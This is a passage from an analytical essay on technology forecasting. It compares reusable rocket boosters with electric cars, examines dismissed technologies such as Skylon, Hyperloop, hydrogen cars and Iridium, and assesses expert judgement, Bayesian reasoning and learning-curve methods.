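| 2016 | IEA: over 30 million on the road by 2025 | About 80 million |
| 2016 | Tesla: 500,000 cars a year by 2018 | About 255,000 built in 2018 |
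| 2019 | IEA: 23 million sold in 2030 | Over 20 million sold in 2025 |
| 2020 | Tesla: 20 million cars a year by 2030 | Best year so far about 1.8 million, in 2023 |
| 2025 | IEA: more than 20 million sold in 2025 | More than 20 million |
| 2025 | BloombergNEF: pack prices to fall 3% in 2026 | Rose 5% |

Most of the early numbers were too high. Several were targets that politicians and companies set partly to encourage buyers and suppliers, so it is a little unfair to score them as predictions, although some people did treat them that way. In 2011 the US Department of Energy defended the million-car goal by adding up carmakers' production plans, which came to 1.2 million cars. Fisker, a start-up that went bankrupt in 2013, accounted for nearly a fifth of the total. NASA's contractors had made the same mistake with the Shuttle when they counted the missions its future users hoped to fly.

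Better Place raised about $850 million to build stations where a machine would replace an electric car's empty battery with a full one. Swapping would have dealt with the car's limited range, and drivers would not have had to buy the expensive battery because the company would own it. But the company needed a network of stations before it could attract many drivers, and only Renault built a car that could use them. Better Place's failure is weak evidence against electric cars, since most of its problems came from battery swapping.

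From about 2015 the long-range forecasts were too low. OPEC raised its forecast of electric vehicles on the road in 2040 from 46 million to 266 million in a single year. The IEA's central scenario for 2040 rose from 150 million electric cars in 2016 to 280 million in 2017 and 300 million in 2018. The IEA now expects up to 510 million electric vehicles in 2035. OPEC and the oil companies had an interest in low numbers, and Renault-Nissan and Tesla had an interest in high ones. Commercial interest can't fully explain the low forecasts, though, because the IEA's were also too low and it sold neither oil nor cars.

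The IEA's long-range figures are partly defensible because they are scenarios that assume governments will carry out only the policies they have already adopted or announced. When China and Europe later went further, the figures were bound to be too low. But anyone who used them as forecasts was in effect predicting that governments would adopt no new policies for decades.

The battery forecast was probably the most important error. The National Research Council, which later published the sceptical study of the Air Force's reusable booster, thought a steep early drop in cost was unlikely because factories already made lithium-ion cells in huge numbers for laptops and phones. The argument was sensible, but it failed because cars need so much more battery capacity than phones. One 60 kWh pack holds as much energy as about 5,000 phone batteries.

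In the early 2010s, battery prices, which were public, were a better guide to the future of electric cars than sales, which were misleading. Battery prices fell by about 65% between 2010 and 2015. Electric cars still made up less than 1% of sales over that period, and by 2013 a sceptic could point to a string of missed targets and two prominent bankruptcies.

Short-range sales forecasts have been much more accurate. The IEA notes that sales in 2025 matched what it had expected a year earlier. Tesla's two forecasts of 500,000 cars a year, though, suggest that accuracy depends on more than the time horizon. The company met its six-year target almost exactly but missed the more ambitious one, which it set after customers had placed hundreds of thousands of orders for the Model 3.

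### Cars and boosters, point by point

The two cases are most alike in how sceptics reasoned about cost. Marchionne's figure of a $14,000 loss per car and ULA's estimate that a booster had to fly ten times to break even each applied to one company at one time. Both became misleading when people applied them to companies with different costs, or to later years. Sceptics in both fields also cited an expensive failure, the Shuttle or the EV1, but the successful designs left out its most expensive parts. SpaceX had no winged orbiter to refurbish, and Tesla did not use lead-acid batteries. Promoters in both fields were broadly right about the direction of change, but the dates they predicted were often years too early.

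Reusable boosters depended on far fewer companies than electric cars did. Until Blue Origin landed a booster in November 2025, SpaceX was the only company that had recovered one intact by propulsive landing after an orbital launch. If SpaceX had gone bankrupt in 2008, after its first three rockets failed, reuse might have come more than a decade later than it did. Electric cars survived GM's retreat, Better Place's collapse and Renault-Nissan's disappointments, and they would probably have survived the failure of Tesla. Chinese carmakers supplied 60% of the world's electric cars in 2025. A forecast about boosters was largely a forecast about one firm and its owner's patience, which are much harder to predict from general trends. Electric cars also depended on a few companies in the 1990s, and the withdrawal of those carmakers was enough to stop them.

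Established companies fell behind in both industries, but carmakers less so. Carmakers that mainly sell petrol cars still have about 55% of electric sales, according to the IEA. A car company can launch a battery-powered model within a few years and sell it beside its petrol cars, while ULA and ArianeGroup would have needed something close to a new rocket to make their stages reusable.

The two technologies also produced different kinds of evidence. A single landing in December 2015 proved that a booster could come back intact, but no one electric car could have settled the argument about cost and adoption. Forecasters of electric vehicles had far more data to work with, including yearly battery prices and monthly sales figures from dozens of countries. The equivalent figure for boosters was the cost of refurbishment, which SpaceX kept private.

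The analogy fails most clearly in how costs fell. Batteries became cheaper because factories made more of them, and each fall in price brought in more buyers, whereas a reusable booster saves money because the factory makes fewer boosters. Reuse lowers the cost per kilogram once, by about a quarter in the earlier illustrative example, while battery prices fell by 93% over fifteen years. Forecasters therefore had no reason to expect booster reuse to cut costs as much, and the fall in battery prices is no reason to expect full reuse to do so.

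Demand was a smaller problem for electric cars than for reusable boosters. People already bought about 80 million new cars a year, so an electric car only had to replace a petrol one. Reusable boosters needed a large share of the launches the world was buying in 2015, if not more launches than that. SpaceX eventually became its own main customer with Starlink, which carmakers could not do.

Governments did far more for electric cars than for reusable rockets. Their support for electric cars came to about $60 billion in 2025, or roughly $3,000 a car, mostly through tax breaks. SpaceX estimated its own spending on booster reuse at about $1 billion by 2017. NASA's contracts helped SpaceX greatly, but no law required anyone to fly on a used booster. By contrast, European sales of electric cars stagnated in 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025, when a stricter limit on carbon dioxide emissions took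 effect.

Sceptics who said electric cars would sell only with subsidies were partly right. American sales dropped when the tax credit ended, and New Zealand's fell by 70% in 2024 after the government removed a discount. But the IEA finds that nearly 70% of the battery cars sold in China in 2025 cost less than their petrol equivalents even before incentives. Subsidies seem to matter most where electric cars are still more expensive, which fits the cost explanation. Government support fell from over 12% of spending on electric cars in 2019 to under 7% in 2025, while sales grew roughly tenfold.

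SES could check the engineering of a used booster and work out how much launching sooner was worth, and SpaceX needed only one such customer to start reflying boosters. Carmakers have to persuade millions of people, many of whom have nowhere to charge a car at home or worry about its resale value. The worry about resale value is reasonable, because used battery cars in five large European markets kept about 35% of their value in 2025, compared with 50% for all cars. On a $40,000 car the difference is $6,000, almost as much as the price of a 60 kWh battery. Launch customers did not face this risk, because SpaceX owned the boosters and bore any loss in their value.

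"Routine" also means different things in the two cases. About 96% of Falcon 9 launches in 2025 used a booster that had flown before, but SpaceX made nearly all of the world's reflights. Dozens of companies sell electric cars, which made up 97% of new cars in Norway in 2025, a quarter worldwide and just under a tenth in the United States. Someone in 2015 would have been right to predict that most new cars would still burn petrol or diesel in 2025, but wrong to predict that SpaceX would still throw most of its boosters away.

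## Dismissed technologies that did not succeed

Many experts doubted reusable boosters and electric cars, and both worked. Counting only the cases people remember creates a selection effect that makes expert doubt seem to mean very little, so disappointments need to be counted too. The Skylon spaceplane, the Hyperloop, hydrogen cars and the satellite networks Iridium and Teledesic all attracted substantial investment and serious doubt, and none met its promoters' forecasts. Some still exist in one form or another, and failure to date doesn't prove that an idea is impossible.

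### Skylon

Skylon was a design for an uncrewed spaceplane that would take off from a runway, reach orbit in a single stage and land back on a runway. Its developer, the British company Reaction Engines, was founded in 1989 by engineers from an earlier spaceplane project that had lost its government funding. Foust reports in *Skylon* that the company said in 2011 that the vehicle could fly in about 2018, be fully operational by 2020, and carry cargo for less than $1,000 per kilogram.

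The design depended on an engine called SABRE, which would burn hydrogen with oxygen from the air until the plane reached 5.5 times the speed of sound, about 1.6 km/s. It would then switch to liquid oxygen from a tank. In the earlier example, a single-stage hydrogen rocket reached orbit with only 12% of its starting mass. If air-breathing flight supplies the first 1.6 km/s, the rocket phase has to add 7.8 km/s, and about 17% of the mass at the switch reaches orbit. The mass of Skylon's wings, air intakes and precooler, a heat exchanger to chill the incoming air before it damaged the engine, would have used up part of this large gain.

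Around 2010 two retired ESA managers, Fredrick Engstrom and Heinz Pfeffer, argued that only large rockets with several stages could reach orbit. They added that studies worldwide had found reusable systems "horrendously expensive", as quoted in The Space Review's *Space tourism is no hoax*. So far they have been right about single-stage vehicles, but they were wrong about reuse in general. The article, which defended Skylon, considered it reasonable to expect a small private space station with monthly paying visitors by 2015, which did not happen.

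Other experts took Skylon more seriously. ESA's engineers reviewed the design and found "no impediments or critical items" that would block further development. According to SpaceNews, the US Air Force Research Laboratory confirmed in 2015 that the engine cycle was feasible, but called a single-stage vehicle "technically very risky" as a first application.

The economic case was weaker. The company's lowest estimate, according to Foust, was $9.5 million a flight. That assumed 70 flights a year, four times as many as the world's busiest rocket family made in 2015. In one company model, development cost $12.3 billion. Spread over 20 years, that adds $8.8 million to each flight at 70 flights a year, or $61.5 million at ten flights a year, before interest.

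Britain awarded the SABRE engine programme a £50 million grant in 2015. *Synergetic Air-Breathing Rocket Engine (SABRE) Programme Evaluation Report 2022* (Scheidlinger, Atkins and colleagues, 2022) found that Reaction Engines, the company developing SABRE, had tested its precooler several times under Mach 5 flight conditions, which nobody had done before. But the company never ran the demonstration engine it had planned to test by the end of 2019. It closed in October 2024 after failing to raise about £20 million (Aviation Week, *Reaction Engines Folds After Funding Shortfall*, 2024), roughly 0.2% of the expected cost of Skylon, the spaceplane SABRE was meant to power.

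The money therefore ran out before anyone could answer the engineering question. No complete SABRE engine ever ran, whereas the X-33 had failed a test. Some of the technology survives in INVICTUS, an ESA programme for an aircraft that will fly at Mach 5 with a precooled hydrogen engine but isn't meant to reach orbit. ADS's *Pioneering programme to develop horizontal space launch* reports that Frazer-Nash, the company leading INVICTUS, took on a team from Reaction Engines. The programme's next review is due in October 2027 (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA’s INVICTUS Hypersonic Programme Clears First Major Review*).

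### Hyperloop

In August 2013 Musk published *Hyperloop Alpha*, a proposal to send 28-seat capsules through a steel tube at up to 1,220 km/h. Pumps would keep the air in the tube at about a thousandth of normal pressure, removing most of the drag. The trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco would take 35 minutes. The line would cost under $6 billion, and tickets would be $20 plus operating costs.

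The $20 is the construction cost divided by 20 years of trips, at 7.4 million a year in each direction. But the paper also put existing traffic between the two areas at 6 million passengers a year in total, which would make the figure $50.

Alon Levy, a mathematician who writes about public transport, disputed the construction cost of Musk's Hyperloop in *Loopy Ideas Are Fine, If You're an Entrepreneur* (Pedestrian Observations, 2013). Musk had budgeted $2.5 billion for more than 500 km of elevated track, or about $5 million per kilometre. Levy compared this with the estimates for California's planned high-speed railway and concluded that viaducts cost about ten times as much. Correcting that one item raises the total cost to $28.5 billion and the cost per trip from $20 to $96, or to nearly $240 with 6 million passengers a year.

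Levy also thought the ride would make people sick. The proposal allowed 480 km/h (133 m/s) on bends with a radius of 1.6 km, and the sideways acceleration there is:

a = v²/r = 133²/1,600 ≈ 11.1 m/s²

That sideways acceleration is greater than gravity. Even if the capsule banked perfectly, so that passengers felt only a downward push, they would feel one and a half times their normal weight. A straighter route would solve the problem but would need more tunnels and more land, so the objection about comfort is partly another objection about cost.

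The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, offered a defence that many people found persuasive. It wrote that Musk's record with SpaceX and Tesla suggested his ideas were "not to be lightly dismissed", although it also recommended Levy's critique. A founder's record is some evidence about what his companies can build, but it is much weaker evidence about the Hyperloop, which Musk left to others, and it does not lower the cost of building viaducts.

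Smil (2025), in *The Hyperloop*, traces proposals for fast travel in tubes back to 1810 and finds that nobody has put a low-pressure line into service. Early reports said a commercial Hyperloop would open in 2017, then in 2019 and 2020. The best-funded company, Hyperloop One, carried two people at 175 km/h on a 500 m track in 2020. Smil calls this "hardly a remarkable achievement", which is a little harsh, because a capsule that speeds up and brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, the limit in Musk's paper, can't go faster than about 180 km/h on a track that short. Reaching 1,220 km/h and stopping again within the same limit would take over 23 km.

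Nobody has paid for a track of that length. Hyperloop One dropped its passenger plans in 2022 and closed at the end of 2023 without a contract to build a working system, according to Reuters' *High-speed transportation firm Hyperloop One to shut down, says report* (2023). The obstacle was cost, since the Hyperloop is physically possible and engineers never got to test it at full speed.

Work on the hyperloop continues on a small scale. According to IO+'s *Hardt Hyperloop makes a comeback with a multi-million investment* (2026), Hardt, a Dutch company with a 420 m test track, raised several million euros this autumn after a company in its group went bankrupt. The same article says Germany's research minister intends to set aside €100 million for the technology. In September 2026 Musk proposed a "precursor" tunnel between Austin and San Antonio, which has no permit or funded route, according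 to Lambert's *Musk pitches 200-mph Austin-San Antonio ‘Hyperloop’ tunnel, again* (2026). Its promised speed of just over 200 mph (320 km/h) is about that of an ordinary high-speed train.

### Hydrogen cars

A fuel-cell car combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air to make electricity for its motor. Drivers can refuel in minutes, and only water comes out of the exhaust. Toyota began selling one, the Mirai, in 2014, when Tesla was still a small company. Toyota later set a target of selling 200,000 hydrogen vehicles by 2030, which it described as "very high". ABI Research's *BMW Furthers Its Hydrogen Ambitions* compares this target with the 27,000 Toyota had sold up to then.

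Musk, who sold battery cars, called fuel cells "fool cells". The serious objection is that hydrogen cars waste energy. If a power station supplies 100 kWh to make hydrogen from water, roughly 70 kWh remains in the gas, 60 after compression and delivery, 33 after the fuel cell and 30 at the wheels. A battery car delivers about 75 kWh to the wheels from the same supply, so a hydrogen car needs about two and a half times as much electricity per kilometre.

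Toyota's bet on hydrogen was nevertheless reasonable at the time. A 60 kWh battery cost about $31,000 at the average price in 2015, and a buyer might well have accepted expensive fuel to avoid that. By 2026 the same battery cost about $6,200. Hydrogen cars lost much of their advantage because a competing technology improved, which is hard to foresee by studying fuel cells.

Hydrogen cars also needed a new network of filling stations, whereas battery cars can charge from an ordinary socket. Few companies wanted to build stations for so few cars. In the United States, the price of hydrogen rose sharply and stations closed, according to InsideEVs' *Toyota's Hydrogen Car Dream Is Falling Apart*.

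Worldwide sales of hydrogen vehicles peaked at 20,704 in 2022 (Hydrogen Industry Leaders, *Global Hydrogen Car Sales Plunge 27% in First Half of 2025*). They fell to 12,866 in 2024 and recovered to 16,011 in 2025 (Argus Media, *China, S Korea drove rebound in 2025 H2 vehicle sales*, 2026). The 2025 total is about one for every 800 battery-only cars. It includes 365 sales in the United States and nearly half were in China, where buyers of commercial vehicles hurried to order before a tax break shrank.

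Hydrogen cars work, but cost again held them back, along with a lack of fuel. That may still change. Stellantis and General Motors have given up, Autofile reports, but Hyundai is selling a new model, and Toyota and BMW both plan hydrogen vehicles for 2028. Lorries once looked like a better use for hydrogen, since they travel long distances and can share a few depots. But Argus Media cites a German survey of fleet operators in which the share expecting hydrogen lorries to be at least partly in use by 2030 fell from 80% in 2021 to 44% in 2025.

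### Iridium and Teledesic

Iridium, a company backed by the electronics maker Motorola, spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites to let people make phone calls from anywhere on Earth. The network worked when service began in November 1998, but Iridium filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Ordinary mobile phones had spread faster than expected, and they were smaller and far cheaper to use. The Seattle Times' *The birth and demise of an idea* (2002) says that Iridium and a competitor, ICO, found little demand beyond fishing boats and oil rigs.

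New owners then bought Iridium's network for about $25 million, half a percent of what it had cost. At that price, revenue from the fishing boats and oil rigs was enough to keep the network running, though it could not repay the people who built it. Iridium replaced its satellites between 2017 and 2019, launching the new ones on Falcon 9, and had nearly 2.5 million subscribers at the end of 2024.

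Teledesic, a more ambitious project, planned to provide fast internet access from 840 satellites for $9 billion. The Seattle Times notes that this was more satellites than were then in space. Teledesic's backers included Bill Gates of Microsoft and Craig McCaw, who had made a fortune in mobile phones. Many critics considered the project impractical from the outset, according to Satellite Today (2003).

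Teledesic's plan shrank as its dates slipped. Service was due in 2001 with 840 satellites, then in 2002 with about 300. The start moved to 2003 and then 2004, and the last version of the plan had 30 satellites. Teledesic raised about $900 million but suspended construction in October 2002. *Teledesic Comes Down to Earth*, by hibachi, quotes a press release in which the company said it did not think it "prudent, purely on speculation" to keep spending.

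Teledesic's critics were right about the company. A mobile phone company can build its network one city at a time and collect money as it goes, but a satellite company has to launch nearly all of its satellites before it has a customer. After Iridium's bankruptcy and the collapse of telecommunications shares, investors would not take that risk. Teledesic's spokesman insisted there was still demand for the service. Starlink's success two decades later suggests he may have been right, at least about long-run demand.

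### What a list of successes leaves out

Investors and forecasters need to know how often the technologies that experts dismiss go on to succeed. A list of successes that experts once dismissed can instead show how often experts dismiss technologies that later succeed, and that figure can be very different.

Bayes' rule connects them. Let S mean that a proposal succeeds, F that it fails, and D that experts dismiss it. P(S) is the probability of success, and P(S|D) is the probability of success given that experts have dismissed the proposal. Then:

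P(S|D) = P(D|S) × P(S) / [P(D|S) × P(S) + P(D|F) × P(F)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of ambitious proposals succeed, and that experts dismiss 60% of the eventual successes and 90% of the failures. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 succeed, and experts dismiss 30 of those. The other 950 fail, and experts dismiss 855 of them. Of the 885 dismissed proposals, 30 succeed, or 3.4%.

In this example, someone could fill a book with true stories about the 30 successes that experts dismissed. The experts would have misjudged most of the proposals that succeeded, but about 29 out of 30 dismissed proposals would still fail.

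Dismissal isn't very strong evidence here either. It lowers the chance of success only from 5% to 3.4%, because experts dismiss nearly everything. Approval is more informative, since 17% of the proposals they don't dismiss succeed (20 of 115).

Other evidence can outweigh a dismissal. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely for a proposal that will succeed as for one that will fail. The odds of success then rise from 30:855 to 300:855, a probability of 26%. This is a large increase, but the proposal is still more likely to fail.

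Few test results are that informative. If 80% of eventual successes and 40% of failures would pass a test like that of Skylon's precooler (again invented numbers), passing it raises a 3.4% chance of success to only 6.6%. Falcon 9's soft landings in the sea in 2014 were probably better evidence, since a design with a basic flaw would have been unlikely to get that far, but they were evidence about the engineering, not the cost. Ten enthusiastic articles based on one company announcement count as only one piece of evidence.

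The starting rate matters a great deal. The table keeps the experts as they were and changes only the share of proposals that succeed.

| Share of all proposals that succeed | Chance after dismissal | Chance after dismissal and tenfold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 26% |
| 20% | 14% | 63% |

### Why the real rates are hard to measure

Skylon, Hyperloop and the other examples can't show how often dismissed technologies succeed, because a list of known disappointments is just as selective as a list of famous successes. A fair count would have to start from a list made before the results were known.

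An observer in 1997 could have listed the satellite networks Orbcomm, Iridium, Globalstar, ICO and Teledesic. By the end of 2002 the first four had been through bankruptcy and Teledesic had stopped work, so all five would have counted as failures. But the Orbcomm, Iridium and Globalstar networks survived bankruptcy and were still serving customers twenty years later. The number of failures therefore depends on when the observer checks and whether success means a working service or a return for the first investors.

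It also depends on how broadly the observer defines the proposal.

| Proposal | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Skylon | Single-stage spaceplane in service: no | Reusable launcher that lowers costs: yes |
| Hyperloop | Los Angeles to San Francisco line: no | Any low-pressure passenger line: no |
| Hydrogen cars | Mass-market car: no | Any hydrogen vehicle on regular sale: yes |
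| Iridium | Profit for the first investors: no | Lasting satellite phone service: yes |
| Teledesic | Its own network: no | Broadband from low orbit: yes |

The same five cases score zero out of five under the narrow definitions and four out of five under the broad ones. Promoters tend to prefer the broad definitions, and sceptics the narrow ones. Either set is defensible if the forecaster chooses it before looking at the results and also applies it to successes.

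Deciding who counts as an expert is also hard. ESA's engineers passed Skylon around the time two of the agency's former managers called such vehicles impossible. Experts on cars included Toyota, which backed hydrogen and doubted batteries. "Dismissal" can mean anything from Levy's verdict that Hyperloop had "no redeeming feature" to the Air Force laboratory's warning about risk. Counting every doubt as a dismissal makes experts look foolish whenever a technology succeeds, but counting only flat denials leaves very few cases.

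Many proposals also disappear before anyone bothers to criticise them in print. Leaving them out makes the success rate look higher than it is.

Finally, expert doubt can help cause the failure that experts predict. Reaction Engines closed because it could not raise £20 million, and investors who had read that single-stage vehicles were very risky had a good reason not to invest. Someone counting past cases would record this as a correct dismissal, even though nobody found out whether the engine worked.

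## How well forecasting methods would have done

In the autumn of 2012 SpaceX was making its first low hops with Grasshopper, and fewer than 1% of new cars were electric. Someone who wanted to forecast the future of reusable rockets or electric cars could ask experts, extend past cost trends, look up how similar projects had turned out, or build a cost model of the machine. Researchers have measured how accurate several of these methods are, but much of that evidence came after 2012.

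### Expert judgement

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistaken expert predictions in a 1962 chapter, reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). He sorted them into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", an expert has all the relevant facts but can't see what they imply. In a "failure of imagination", the expert doesn't allow for something that nobody has yet discovered or done.

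One of Clarke's examples is J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he assumed a wasteful route and such gentle acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. ULA's reuse index had a similar but much smaller error because its inputs did not fit SpaceX.

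In a talk in about 1970, Clarke illustrated failure of imagination with the example of the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who supposedly said that Britain didn't need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. Carissa Christensen's remark about satellite television companies is a milder case of the same failure, because it left out broadband.

Clarke's list has the same selection effect as any list of famous successes, and his record was mixed. In the same talk he predicted home screens connected to a global electronic library, but also expected trained animals to be doing housework by 2001. His 1962 conclusion, that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough, is almost impossible to test. It also includes no date or price, and most of the argument about boosters was over those.

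The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured accuracy instead. He asked political and economic experts to put probabilities on sets of three possible outcomes. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years' experience. According to Collins, the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* did barely better than giving every outcome a 33% chance, though they beat undergraduates. Expertise increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

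Experts' accuracy also depends on the subject. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. A preprint of the study reports that on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range, accuracy fell faster as the forecast range grew.

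If the same holds for technology, a forecaster in 2012 had more reason to trust rocket engineers' predictions about landing a booster than their predictions about the cost of reflying one. Engineers could check their landing predictions against test flights within months, but nobody had a track record of predicting refurbishment costs.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested and compared two kinds of cost forecast, one from structured surveys of experts (known as expert elicitations) and the other based on past costs and production. All the forecasts were for 2019 and were made at most ten years earlier. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, the six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a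 machine that makes hydrogen from water).

The trend-based ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The trend-based central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches usually overestimated costs. Meng and colleagues did not test batteries or rockets, so their results are only indirect evidence about either.

Fear of ridicule may explain part of the experts' caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they risk being "laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost over ten years. But fear can't explain all of it, because extending past trends would have missed some of the same falls. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that experts surveyed in 2015 did not foresee how cheap wind power would become by 2020. Over those five years,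 the learning rate for onshore wind was 35 to 46%, two to four times its long-term average.

Nor are experts always too cautious. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?*

Experts may be more reliable when they answer an easier question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. Researchers then use the ratings to look up the learning rates of similar products. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. In 2012 this method would probably have given a high learning rate for battery cells, which are small and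 standardised, and a low one for rockets.

### Experts against simple rules

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and developments in related technologies. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute has now scored the 38 questions whose answers are known, as its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains.

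The participants were too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Adjusting every forecast towards faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

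Individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, but it was not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

The no-change rule can be right in most years and still miss an important change. Suppose someone had asked at the start of each year from 2012 to 2017 whether SpaceX would refly a booster that year. Answering "no" every time would have been right in five years out of six, but it would not have helped ULA and ArianeGroup, which were designing rockets to fly into the 2030s. The trend rule would have done no better, because there were no reflights to extrapolate from until the first one.

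Longer-range forecasts are harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes writers for defending long-range forecasting with a few successes or dismissing it with a few failures. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can be hard to judge. A 1980 forecast, reproduced by Coefficient Giving, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and whether the forecast succeeded depends on how close it had to be.

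"Reuse will not pay" is a much worse forecast because it doesn't specify a company, a flight rate or a date. ULA's claim that a booster had to fly ten times to break even was at least specific enough for others to check.

### Learning curves

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. His rule, now known as Wright's law, gives the cost of the xth unit as:

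C(x) = C1·x^(−b)

C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level. Starting from the first unit, ten doublings bring total production to 1,024 units, and twenty bring it to more than a million.

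Moore's law is a simpler alternative. It originally described computer chips, but forecasters also use a general version in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It used hindcasts, fitting each formula to the data up to some past date, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the paper dropped it from the comparison.

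The two laws perform alike because production usually grows by a steady percentage too. If total production doubles every three years, a 20% fall per doubling is the same as a 7% fall per year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually miss in the same direction, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how quickly the errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which follows a steady trend but gets knocked off course every year. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error is:

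Ξ = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. Ξ is measured in units of K², where K is the typical size of the technology's yearly fluctuations. The τ term accounts for random shocks, which accumulate, and the τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated trend, which throws the forecast further off each year.

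The table shows the typical error for a technology whose cost fluctuates by about 10% a year around its trend. An error of 2 means the forecast is twice or half the actual cost.

| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the model against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because one good year tends to follow another. Once they allowed for that, the model matched the errors well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

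They also forecast future prices for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected the trend of about a 10% fall each year to continue, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Extending that trend to 2023 gives about $0.30. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) puts the actual price that year at $0.31 in 2023 dollars, or roughly $0.24 in 2013 dollars, so the forecast was good but a little high.

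Large energy models did much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate cut costs by 80%, while the average projection implied a cut of 23%. The modellers called these figures projections, not forecasts, but governments used them to plan.

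Many of those models included a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Gambhir (2021) reasonably warns that shortages of materials or physical limits could still stop a learning curve, but the modellers set their minimum costs too high. The problem persists. *Are we too pessimistic* (Vatankhah Ghadim et al.) reviewed more than 40 studies of solar power, wind power and lithium-ion batteries, and found that most projected costs for 2050 were close to what people already pay.

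The evidence for learning curves also has a selection effect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The good hindcasts therefore apply to technologies that were already getting cheaper. A forecaster has to decide whether a new technology belongs in that group, and can't use the formula to do so.

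### Batteries in 2012

Lithium-ion batteries did belong in it, but learning curves would still have been hard to apply to them in 2012. BloombergNEF's price series for battery packs began in 2010, which gave only two yearly changes, and Farmer and Lafond's error formula needs at least four. Wright's law also needs a figure for past production, and a forecaster would have had to choose between two sensible ways to count it.

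One was to count only electric cars. There were about 17,000 in 2010 and 10 million in 2020, a little over nine doublings. At a learning rate of 19%, packs would have become 86% cheaper, and they actually became 89% cheaper. (This is partly circular, since the 19% comes from a period that includes those years.)

The other was to count all lithium-ion cells. Suppose, for illustration, that factories had already made 100 million kWh of them for phones and laptops by 2010. Ten million cars with 50 kWh batteries would add 500 million kWh, so total production would grow sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. Packs would then become only 42% cheaper, not far from the National Research Council's forecast of about a third.

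With the same learning rate and number of cars, a 60 kWh pack in 2020 would cost about $12,700 by the first count and $51,000 by the second. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds the same problem in forecasts for electrolysers, where defensible ways of setting up the curve gave materially different costs even with the same learning rate.

By 2015 a forecaster could extrapolate from five yearly changes in battery pack prices. Prices had fallen by about 19% a year, to $517 per kWh, and at that rate would reach about $63 in 2025. The actual price was about $111. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and their fitted line suggests a yearly fluctuation of about 18% for battery packs. The typical error over ten years is then a factor of four, which gives a range of $16 to $250.

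Although that range was wide, almost all of it lay far below the 2015 price, so the forecaster could be fairly confident that electric cars would become much cheaper. The forecaster could not tell from it whether they would match petrol cars on price. In the earlier example, that required $67 per kWh for a car with a 60 kWh battery.

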